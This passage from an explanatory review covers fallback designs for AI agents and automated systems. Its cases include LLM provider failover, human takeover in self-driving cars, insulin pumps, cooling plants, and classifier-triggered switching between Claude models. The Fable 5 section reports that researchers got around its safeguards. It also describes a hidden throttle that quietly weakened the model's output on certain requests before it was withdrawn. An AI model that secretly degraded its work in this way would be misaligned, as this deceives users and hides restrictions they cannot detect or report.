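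One version of the system sent the second provider only the last message, and another sent the whole conversation. Over five runs, the version that sent only the last message recovered the fact in none of 750 attempts, and the other version recovered it in 744 of 750. In the remaining six, the second provider's model left out a detail, such as the day in a date. Sending the whole conversation did not clearly change the typical response time.

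The zero was almost inevitable, since a model can't repeat a fact it has never received. It may also misrepresent existing products. According to the paper, services such as LiteLLM forward the identical request, which in the usual format already contains the whole conversation. The five runs reused the same 150 conversations, so the evidence is closer to 150 independent tests than to 750.

When another model takes over from an agent, it may not have a record of everything the agent has already done. If the refund agent issues a payment just before an outage and the forwarded conversation doesn't mention it, the substitute might pay the customer again. ContinuityBench didn't test cases like this.

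Forwarding conversation histories to the second provider worked almost perfectly with five simultaneous conversations, but the success rate fell to about 28% with 100. The test program kept all the histories in one shared store, and simultaneous updates mixed them up, so the second provider received fragments of other conversations. Giving each conversation its own copy solved the problem. In a commercial service, the same mistake could reveal one customer's information to another.

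The other problem disabled the fallback. Pandey and Singh were testing Google's Gemini as a fallback, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. When the first provider failed, 100 conversations moved to Gemini at once. Gemini accepted a few requests and refused the rest, and the test system retried each refused request after exactly two seconds. The requests therefore kept arriving together, at up to 3,000 a minute, or 200 times the allowance, and the limit never had time to reset. Eventually the test system ran out of network connections and crashed.

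The remedy was exponential backoff with jitter, which roughly doubles the wait after each refusal and adds a random delay so that requests don't all return together:

wait in seconds = min(30, 2^*a* + a random number between 0 and 1)

Here *a* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. Pandey and Singh call this fix necessary and sufficient, but their final test also replaced Gemini with Anthropic's Claude, so it can't show which change solved the problem. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take more than six minutes, but five retries under this formula take at most 36 seconds. Better timing stops retries from blocking a fallback, but the fallback also needs enough capacity for the work it takes over.

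### Small models that made failures worse

Chauhan and Pendyala (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, tested language models that control how HAProxy, a program that distributes requests among servers, responds to faults. About a third of the servers returned an error on 5% of requests throughout each ten-minute run. Every ten seconds, a language model received the servers' error rates and could reduce a server's share of requests or "drain" the server (send it no new requests). Fixed limits allowed at most one drain per decision.

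The experiment covered 15 models with three to nine servers, in 224 runs. Most models with at least 3 billion active parameters (the internal numbers a model uses at each step) reduced errors by a median of about 88%. Smaller models were usually unreliable, and one never drained a server. The worst run produced nearly eight times as many errors as leaving the servers alone.

That run had one faulty server out of three, so sending all the traffic to the faulty one would only have tripled the errors. The rest of the increase probably came from periods when the model had left no server in service. A limit of one drain per decision doesn't prevent this, because three decisions can drain all three servers. The system also needed a rule that kept a minimum number of servers in service.

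OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B reduced errors by 88% at low reasoning effort, when it kept to the ten-second schedule, but by only 74% at high effort, when it took about 18 seconds per decision. Draining servers also slowed the service because the remaining servers had to take on their work. When the larger models made the decisions, the slowest 5% of requests took more than 40 milliseconds, compared with about 16 without intervention.

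In 149 runs, the model at some point drained exactly the faulty servers, but in 83 of those runs it had reversed the decision by the end. This may be partly because the model was instructed to restore a server gradually once its errors had stayed at zero. A drained server gets no new requests, so it soon shows no errors even if it is still faulty. The model therefore had no evidence of recovery, just as the retailer has no evidence about a refund agent it has switched off.

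Chauhan and Pendyala compared the models only with doing nothing. Healthy servers in this test never returned an error, so a fixed rule could have drained any server that did. Draining one such server every ten seconds would have removed about 97% of the errors, roughly as many as the best individual runs did. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model is better than no response, but not that it is better than an ordinary circuit breaker.

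### Shared faults and rare failures

The experiments differ in how much they exposed the fallback to the stress that disabled the agent and whether they tested the return of control.

| Experiment | Fault or disturbance | Stress on the fallback | Return of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Simplex | Agent and backup propose unsafe plans | Same crowded space; the backup is also unreliable | Tested with 12 robots |
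| Delivery robot | Agent's steering reverses | Same path and sensors; the backup's steering works | Tested |
| Confidence weight | Tilted pole; changed charging demand | Same tasks; wrong masses in the pole test | Impossible, as the weight can only fall |
| ContinuityBench | First provider fails | 100 conversations at once; no injected fault | Not tested, as the fault came at the last message |
| HAProxy | Some servers return errors | Extra load on healthy servers | Attempted, but faulty servers never recovered |

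SIGMA's simpler controller was also tested separately, in simulations of four intersections in Kolkata. The test did not include emergency priority, which is lost when SIGMA falls back to this controller.

None of the five experiments in the table deliberately disabled a part that the agent and its fallback shared. In the robot test, for example, the fault reversed only the agent's commands. Crossed wires that reversed the motors would have made the backup steer the wrong way too. Pandey and Singh injected only one outage per conversation, so they didn't test what happens if the second provider also fails.

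Tests also need to be very large to rule out rare failures. With the longest prediction time, the physical robot stayed within its limit in all 70 interventions. As a rule of thumb, if *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Seventy successes are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 4%, and showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even that result would apply only to the faults and conditions tested, so runs with reversed steering would not show how a robot performs with an outdated map.

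Repeating trials of the same fault doesn't help find failures that nobody has imagined. In ContinuityBench, the mixed-up conversations and the retry storm were not injected faults, and both appeared only when many conversations ran at once. Testing at realistic load can uncover such problems but can't show how many remain.

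## Studies of people who must take over

The fallbacks in those experiments were all programs, but in many real schemes the last fallback is a person. How well that person takes over depends on what they were doing beforehand and how recently they last did the job themselves.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make its operators' job harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Something is usually wrong when operators take over, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. One who has only watched for months may overshoot, and then be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake. Operators also need to understand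 what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out, but an operator who has to act at once doesn't have time to do so.

Bainbridge's paper has no experiment of its own. Later researchers have tested its main claims, most thoroughly with drivers.

### How long drivers take

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a film, but must take over when the car signals. Takeover time runs from that signal, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The average of the 520 mean times was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres. The means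 ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

The table shows the average effect when experimenters changed one condition and kept the others the same. The figures for closed eyes and audible alerts come from five or fewer studies each.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
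| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Audible alert instead of a visual one only | −1.41 s |

Drivers who have more time to take over use more of it, so a long takeover time may only mean that the driver had no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future research separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

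Average times are also a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. Conditions with longer mean times had a wider spread, and the distributions have a long tail of slow drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles, including an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for such data, about 8% of these drivers would have needed more than seven seconds, the warning many experiments use, and about 1% would have needed more than ten. The situation wasn't urgent, so some of them could probably have been faster.

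The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. These left drivers an average of six seconds after their first action. A longer warning isn't always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The review therefore proposes that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, though researchers don't yet know how large the buffer should be.

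A car can give such a warning only if it detects the problem early enough. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars drifting out of their lane alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left it. That is less than the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' data.

### Driving after control returns

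Drivers can take over quickly and then drive badly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Danger may explain part of this, since a driver who is about to hit something reacts fast and is also more likely to crash. But the review links urgent requests to longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that urgency shortened them. The two papers also differ on whether traffic lengthens takeover times, so correlations across such different experiments need caution.

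In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) found that drivers took over less well after doing another task, particularly one that made the same demands on them as driving. They found only weak evidence that shorter warnings made takeovers worse.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars controlled steering and speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. In 2,031 of the takeovers they analysed, the car was closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When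 drivers braked, the time to collision was on average shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because the gap was already closing and braking takes time to reverse that. But a firm that stopped measuring risk once a person had taken over would miss what is often the most dangerous moment.

### People who only watch

Citing laboratory studies from 1950, Bainbridge claimed that nobody can effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

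Long automated drives can make people sleepier and less engaged, particularly on monotonous routes, according to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026). *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* adds that drivers probably lose track of the traffic, especially while talking or using a phone. Findings on mental workload are mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (2025).

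Similar evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was looking for polyps, and another in which doctors reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support.

Much less is known about people who supervise language-model agents, but a calculation shows why reviewing every decision can help less than expected. Suppose a clerk checks all of the refund agent's 1,000 daily decisions, catches 60% of the mistakes and wrongly reverses 3% of the correct decisions. On an ordinary day, the clerk fixes 30 of the agent's 50 mistakes but adds about 28. If the agent's accuracy falls to 85%, the clerk fixes 90 mistakes and adds about 26. That leaves about 86 mistakes, slightly more than the 80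 the rules would make.

At 30 seconds per decision, this review takes more than eight hours a day. A clerk who grew bored and caught only 40% of the mistakes would make the results worse on ordinary days. Bainbridge describes an early study in which computer assistance similarly reduced performance, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

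Like a substitute model, a person who takes over unfinished work needs to know what the agent has already done. A clerk who takes over half-finished refunds would need at least a list of payments made, any promises to customers, and the reason the fallback was triggered.

A fallback can also send people more cases than they can handle. At three minutes per request, two clerks can decide 320 requests in an eight-hour day. If 1,000 arrive daily, the queue grows by 680 every day the agent is off. Waymo's remote staff became overloaded when many of its driverless cars needed help at once.

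### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

The study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that working with AI erodes skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but they used it only on some days. The study followed 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, for about three months before and three months after the AI was introduced.

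| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The last row shows a problem with using people as a baseline. AI appears to add about three points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but the result with AI is about three points lower than the same doctors' earlier record. Although neither difference is statistically clear, a firm that measured its staff only after introducing an agent could mistake a decline in its staff for an improvement from the agent.

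The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI over the same months. Anything else that changed around the turn of the year could be responsible. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra workload might explain the result.

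The additional patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The study also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The decline was also larger among the five female endoscopists, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues say this could explain the large falls at the centres with the best initial results. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

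*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Inexperienced endoscopists found one in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the first and last periods almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist did each examination.

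The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced group, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors once AI was no longer available, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss may therefore be temporary. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI for good than for one whose AI fails suddenly during a working day, which neither study tested.

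A hospital would struggle to notice the problem in one doctor. By the earlier formula for the smallest detectable fall, reliably detecting a drop from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 330 unaided examinations. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 each in the three months after AI was introduced.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

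The Act's obligation to provide backup is weaker. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", is one way to achieve this. The Act sets no limit on takeover time and doesn't require anyone to rehearse a takeover. Its requirement that people be able to stop a system suits one that sorts job applications better than one that schedules hospital beds.

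These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety legislation.

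### The case for people, and drills to prepare them

People can notice trouble that no trigger covers. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. This shows that drivers often step in on their own judgment, as some diabetes patients do when they take back insulin dosing from an automated pump. It doesn't show that drivers are quicker than an alarm, because pressing the brake is often what switches such a system off.

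A person is also unlikely to share the agent's software faults, although corrupted delivery records could mislead a clerk too. Written procedures can't cover every situation, and Bainbridge thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on the operators' intelligence to fill the gaps.

The available time largely determines whether a human fallback is realistic. Bainbridge argues that people can shut a process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and she says engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable. Between these extremes, a well-practised manual response can give people more time.

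Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses to particular faults. The takeover studies offer some support for practice, since drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, though they may have been expecting another request. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice.

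Chemical plants are a promising place for such drills because separate safety systems shut equipment down when pressure or temperature gets too high, whether or not the AI is running. Some plants already give AI direct control. In a field test by the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR, a learning program ran part of a plant for 35 days.

A drill might begin with a program whose settings make a distillation column oscillate. The console operator switches the program off without asking a manager, and observers time how long the crew takes to hold the column steady by hand, against a target of perhaps 30 minutes. The crew loses the program's recommended settings and alarm sorting, and some junior staff may find they have never run the column without them. A longer exercise could test whether the plant can operate for 72 hours without AI. Afterwards, the program would be switched back on only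 to make suggestions, which the crew would compare with their own decisions while keeping control of the column.

The refund retailer's staff could get some of this practice with little extra work. They already audit 50 random requests a day, and they could decide each one before seeing the agent's answer. This wouldn't prepare them for 1,000 requests at once or for cases the agent had left half-finished, so the firm would still need to switch the agent off for a full day now and then.

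## Records of fallbacks in deployed systems

Three cases of fallbacks in everyday use are well documented. The operators of two cooling plants switched their agent off on alternate days, though they did so to measure its savings. Some insulin pumps hand dosing back to the patient. The operator of Claude Fable 5, a language model, passes some requests to an older model.

### Cooling plants

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that chooses settings for the chillers, pumps and cooling towers in several Google data centres. A conventional control program runs this equipment by fixed rules, which are dependable but can't find the most efficient settings for every mix of weather and demand. Every five minutes, the AI system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use, and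 sends the best permitted ones to the plant, where the local control system checks them again. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the plant moves automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time and return to the fixed rules.

At launch, cooling efficiency was 12% better than the plants' past performance, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Google kept the AI within narrow operating limits, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the fallback was triggered. Because the gains are measured against past performance, they also include the effects of anything else that changed in those months.

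Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, testing a similar agent on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the agent and the ordinary rules ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, although engineers had already tuned the rules for efficiency.

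Three conditions returned control to the rules:

- The agent broke a limit by more than the permitted amount.
- It produced no action at all.
- Google or Trane, the company that managed the control system, disliked its recommendations and switched it off.

The agent sometimes had no allowed action even when nothing was wrong with the plant, because its 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings could contradict each other. The building managers had never needed to specify their requirements so exactly. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to find the conflicts and relax some of the limits. They also found that the ordinary rule-based controller broke the sensor limits about as often as the agent did. A fallback trigger that applied those limits only to the agent could therefore switch the plant to a controller that was no better at staying within them.

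Some exits helped the engineers find faulty sensor data. But Luo and colleagues publish no count of exits, so nobody can work out how much extra energy the fallbacks used. After a manual exit, and apparently after an automatic one too, Trane's staff had to switch the agent back on by hand. If an exit on a Friday evening went unnoticed for 60 hours, a site that normally saved 13% would lose about as much energy as the rules use in eight hours, a modest loss for a fallback that keeps the building cool.

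Public evidence on learned cooling is still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) bases its case for commercial cooling on these two trials and describes them as field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Without a public primary source, it doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, say their core algorithm is similar to the one used in those data centres.

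### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and too much or too little is dangerous. A hybrid closed-loop pump adjusts the background dose automatically using readings from a glucose sensor, but the patient still has to enter meals. If the readings are missing or doubtful, or the pump has been dosing at its limit for too long, it leaves automatic mode, possibly while the patient is asleep. It then delivers a preset background dose and leaves the other decisions to the patient.

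Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop insulin system on the market, often fell back to manual mode. *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* reports that children who had previously used injections had 8.4 exits from automated mode a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 in the third month. Patients also had to calibrate the sensor two to four times a day, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*.

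Its successor, the 780G, falls back much less. In its main trial, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, participants had 1.2 exits from automatic mode a week and spent over 94% of their time in it. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 exits a week among 4,120 users, of which the pump started 0.4 and the user 0.5.

Many of the trial's exits from automatic mode were related more to upkeep than to danger. The most common reasons were that the user had switched automatic mode off (0.3 exits a week), had not calibrated the sensor (0.3), or had let it expire (0.2). In the last two cases, the pump first entered a holding state called "safe basal", in which it delivered a fixed background dose, and left automatic mode only when that state timed out. About a quarter of all exits happened overnight.

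A newer sensor needs no calibration, which removes one of these causes but doesn't make the pump more tolerant of bad readings. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* reports an average of 0.1 exits a day among about 36,000 everyday users of this sensor. Because that figure is rounded, the actual average could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1 exit a week, so it doesn't establish a further improvement.

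The 4,120 users spent 5.9% of their time, or about ten hours a week, outside automatic mode. Each exit lasted 11 hours on average, though a minority who stayed out for days may account for much of this average.

The preset dose that takes over can also be out of date. According to *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People*, the 670G and 780G base their automatic dose on the patient's total insulin over the previous two to six days. A growing child's preset rates could therefore become too low without anyone noticing until the pump fell back on them. Tandem's Control-IQ starts from the preset rates even in automatic mode, so an outdated setting should be noticed sooner.

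### Patients who gave up the pump

*Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, reports that 33% of adults had stopped using the 670G after 12 months, and 30% of children after six. The main reasons were sensor errors, too many alarms, and the work of calibrations and finger-prick tests. Some users of closed-loop systems said alarms disturbed their sleep and social lives. According to the review, the 780G improved on many of these problems.

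Other patients kept the pump but used automatic mode less. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, the share of time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months, and ten of the 71 participants eventually stopped using it. By contrast, *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports no dropouts and 85.6% of time in automatic mode after a year. That programme selected its patients and had them use the sensor alone for a week first, but the study can't show which of these steps helped.

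Patients probably lose more time in the target glucose range by giving up the device than through exits from automatic mode. In the 670G's main trial, adults spent 1.2 more hours a day in that range than before. If automatic mode caused that gain, an 11-hour exit would reduce time in range by about half an hour. A patient with four such exits a week would lose about two hours, while one who stopped using the pump would lose more than eight. A designer who adds a cautious trigger should therefore count the users who may quit because of it, as well as the time the system spends in backup mode.

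### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards; only selected partners could use Mythos 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable, and if they detect certain topics, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Suspected misuse triggers this fallback, not poor performance. Fable is often the more capable model for a flagged request, and Anthropic is concerned that its ability could help an attacker. The case therefore illustrates the downsides of substituting one model for another, but not whether performance triggers work.

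At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned them to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests. The fallback rate varied widely between tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test.

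The Terminal-Bench results give a rough measure of the cost. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. If the attempts that stayed with Fable did as well as Mythos, the average score of those that fell back must have been:

(84.3 − 0.791 × 88.0) / 0.209 ≈ 70%

That is well below Opus's own average. The flagged tasks may have been harder, or Opus may have done worse because it took over partway through. Chance could also explain much of the gap. Comparing these attempts with runs where Opus did the same tasks from the start would help separate these explanations. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Fable and Mythos scored almost the same (80% and 80.3%), so the safeguards barely lowered the score there.

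### False alarms in biology and coding

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. It deliberately set the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, which it calls a safety margin. Anthropic considered this better than delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifiers.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in testing, about 85% of the biology requests that would previously have fallen back to Opus stayed with Fable. These were mostly everyday questions about health and education. Most of the earlier biology fallbacks were therefore unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't give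 the share it misses.

Fable still sends requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, now Opus 5. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research, so Opus has in effect become the main model for those researchers.

At first, the cybersecurity safeguards became stricter. The US government had restricted access to Fable in June after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked this technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. rentierdigital, a personal blog, reports that a coding benchmark's debugging score then fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nine of the 12 tasks had gone to Opus, and the benchmark gave each a zero.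 A user would have received Opus's answer, so the score reflects how often the safeguards were triggered more than the quality of the help.

False alarms in cybersecurity fell by 60% with Fable 5.1, released in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Anthropic said the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

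### The safeguard that users couldn't see

From the start, Anthropic told users when a fallback concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers. But according to the original system card, quoted by the software developer Willison, a safeguard against helping people develop frontier language models would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would make Fable less effective at such work, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, rather than switch to another model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

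This was a hidden throttle. Critics told Fortune (2026) that people expect a tool to do what they ask or tell them that it won't. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but consistent, and only the hidden one damaging. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The revised system card confirms the replacement and says the original throttle had changed the model's capabilities while it ran.

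Anthropic had a practical reason for secrecy, since people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. But a user who gets a poor answer from a secretly weakened model can't tell whether it is a mistake or a restriction, and has no reason to report a false alarm. User complaints prompted Anthropic's investigations of its quality problems in 2025 and 2026, and hidden throttling would make such complaints harder to interpret.

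### Notice and restoration

In all three cases somebody usually learns of the switch, but the person affected isn't always the one who gets the notice.

| System | Who can tell that a switch happened | How the agent returns |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cooling | The plant's operators and engineers | Staff switch it back on |
| Insulin pump | The patient | The patient or carer deals with the cause |
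| Fable in Anthropic's apps | The user, from a notice and a label on the answer | The user selects Fable again |
| Fable in another company's software | The developer, from the response data | The developer's software decides |

A patient needs to know when the pump has stopped adjusting the dose, but an alarm that wakes someone several nights a month is one reason people stop using the system. People in a cooled building hardly need to know which program sets the water temperature.

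Companies that build products on Fable have to set up their own fallback. Without one, a flagged request returns only a refusal, according to the developer guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). Once Opus takes over a conversation, later answers may come directly from Opus without a marker at the point of the switch, so developers have to check the usage record to see which model answered. If the refund retailer recorded only the model it had requested, it would count Opus's mistakes as Fable's. Its customers would know about the substitution only if the retailer told them.

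If Opus, the substitute model, is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, the customer receives a refusal instead. When several agents work together, only the one with the flagged request switches to Opus, so a single job may use more than one model.

After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. This prevents rapid switching, but a single false alarm can affect a long piece of work. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. Users then have to edit the message or start again. The flagged text may not be the user's, since the classifiers also check files and search results. A timer or a test of recovery, as in a circuit breaker, would make little sense here because Fable hasn't broken down. Users can also turn automatic switching off, in which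 case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

False alarms can also cost customers money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests blocked before Fable had produced any output. It now charges for them in biology, distillation and language-model development, to deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says false alarms are least common in these categories. Anthropic hasn't published how many people turned off switching or stopped using Fable because of fallbacks, so the evidence linking false alarms to abandonment comes mainly from the insulin pumps.

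### What is missing without a comparison group

Luo and colleagues could compare the agent with the ordinary rules because they alternated the two by day. Most records of insulin pumps compare patients only with their own past. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* followed 111 children who switched from manual to automatic mode. Their share of time in the target range rose from 66.9% to 76.0% when they switched, which makes it plausible that the pump helped. But the children had just started using a new device, and without a similar group who stayed in manual mode, the study can't separate the effect of automation from that of extra training and attention.

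The *One-year experience* study also links more time in automatic mode to better glucose control. Patients who look after their sensors may be better at managing diabetes in other ways, so this doesn't show that reducing exits would improve their health.

The FLAIR trial, described in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, gives better evidence because it directly compared the 670G with the 780G's new system in adolescents and young adults. With the newer system, participants spent more time in the target glucose range and got fewer alerts, and they had a similar amount of dangerously low glucose. Fewer interruptions didn't seem to make the system less safe. But the newer system also had adjustable targets and automatic correction doses, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from fewer alerts.

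Usage records can also leave out people who quit. Suppose 100 patients start using a pump and 30 give up. If the other 70 spend 85% of their time in automatic mode, a report on current users will show 85%, but the average for everyone who started is about 60%. Counting the people who quit can also be hard. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, a study of an open-source insulin system, 77 participants (14%) stopped sending data within six months. Only 15 said they had stopped using the system, so the dropout rate could be from 3% to 14%.

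None of the three cases shows what would have happened if the agent had continued after the trigger fired. For example, Fable's fallback rate doesn't measure how many attacks the safeguards prevented. Researchers can't ethically make insulin pumps ignore failed sensors at random to find out what would happen, and Anthropic has good reason not to answer suspected attackers as an experiment.

The refund retailer could run such a test safely, because the random live trials that show whether a throttled agent has recovered can also show whether the throttling was justified in the first place. If the agent still handled a tenth of requests, three days of audits would find about 15 mistakes if the alarm was false and about 45 if the agent's accuracy had fallen to 85%.

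## Records of throttling in deployed systems

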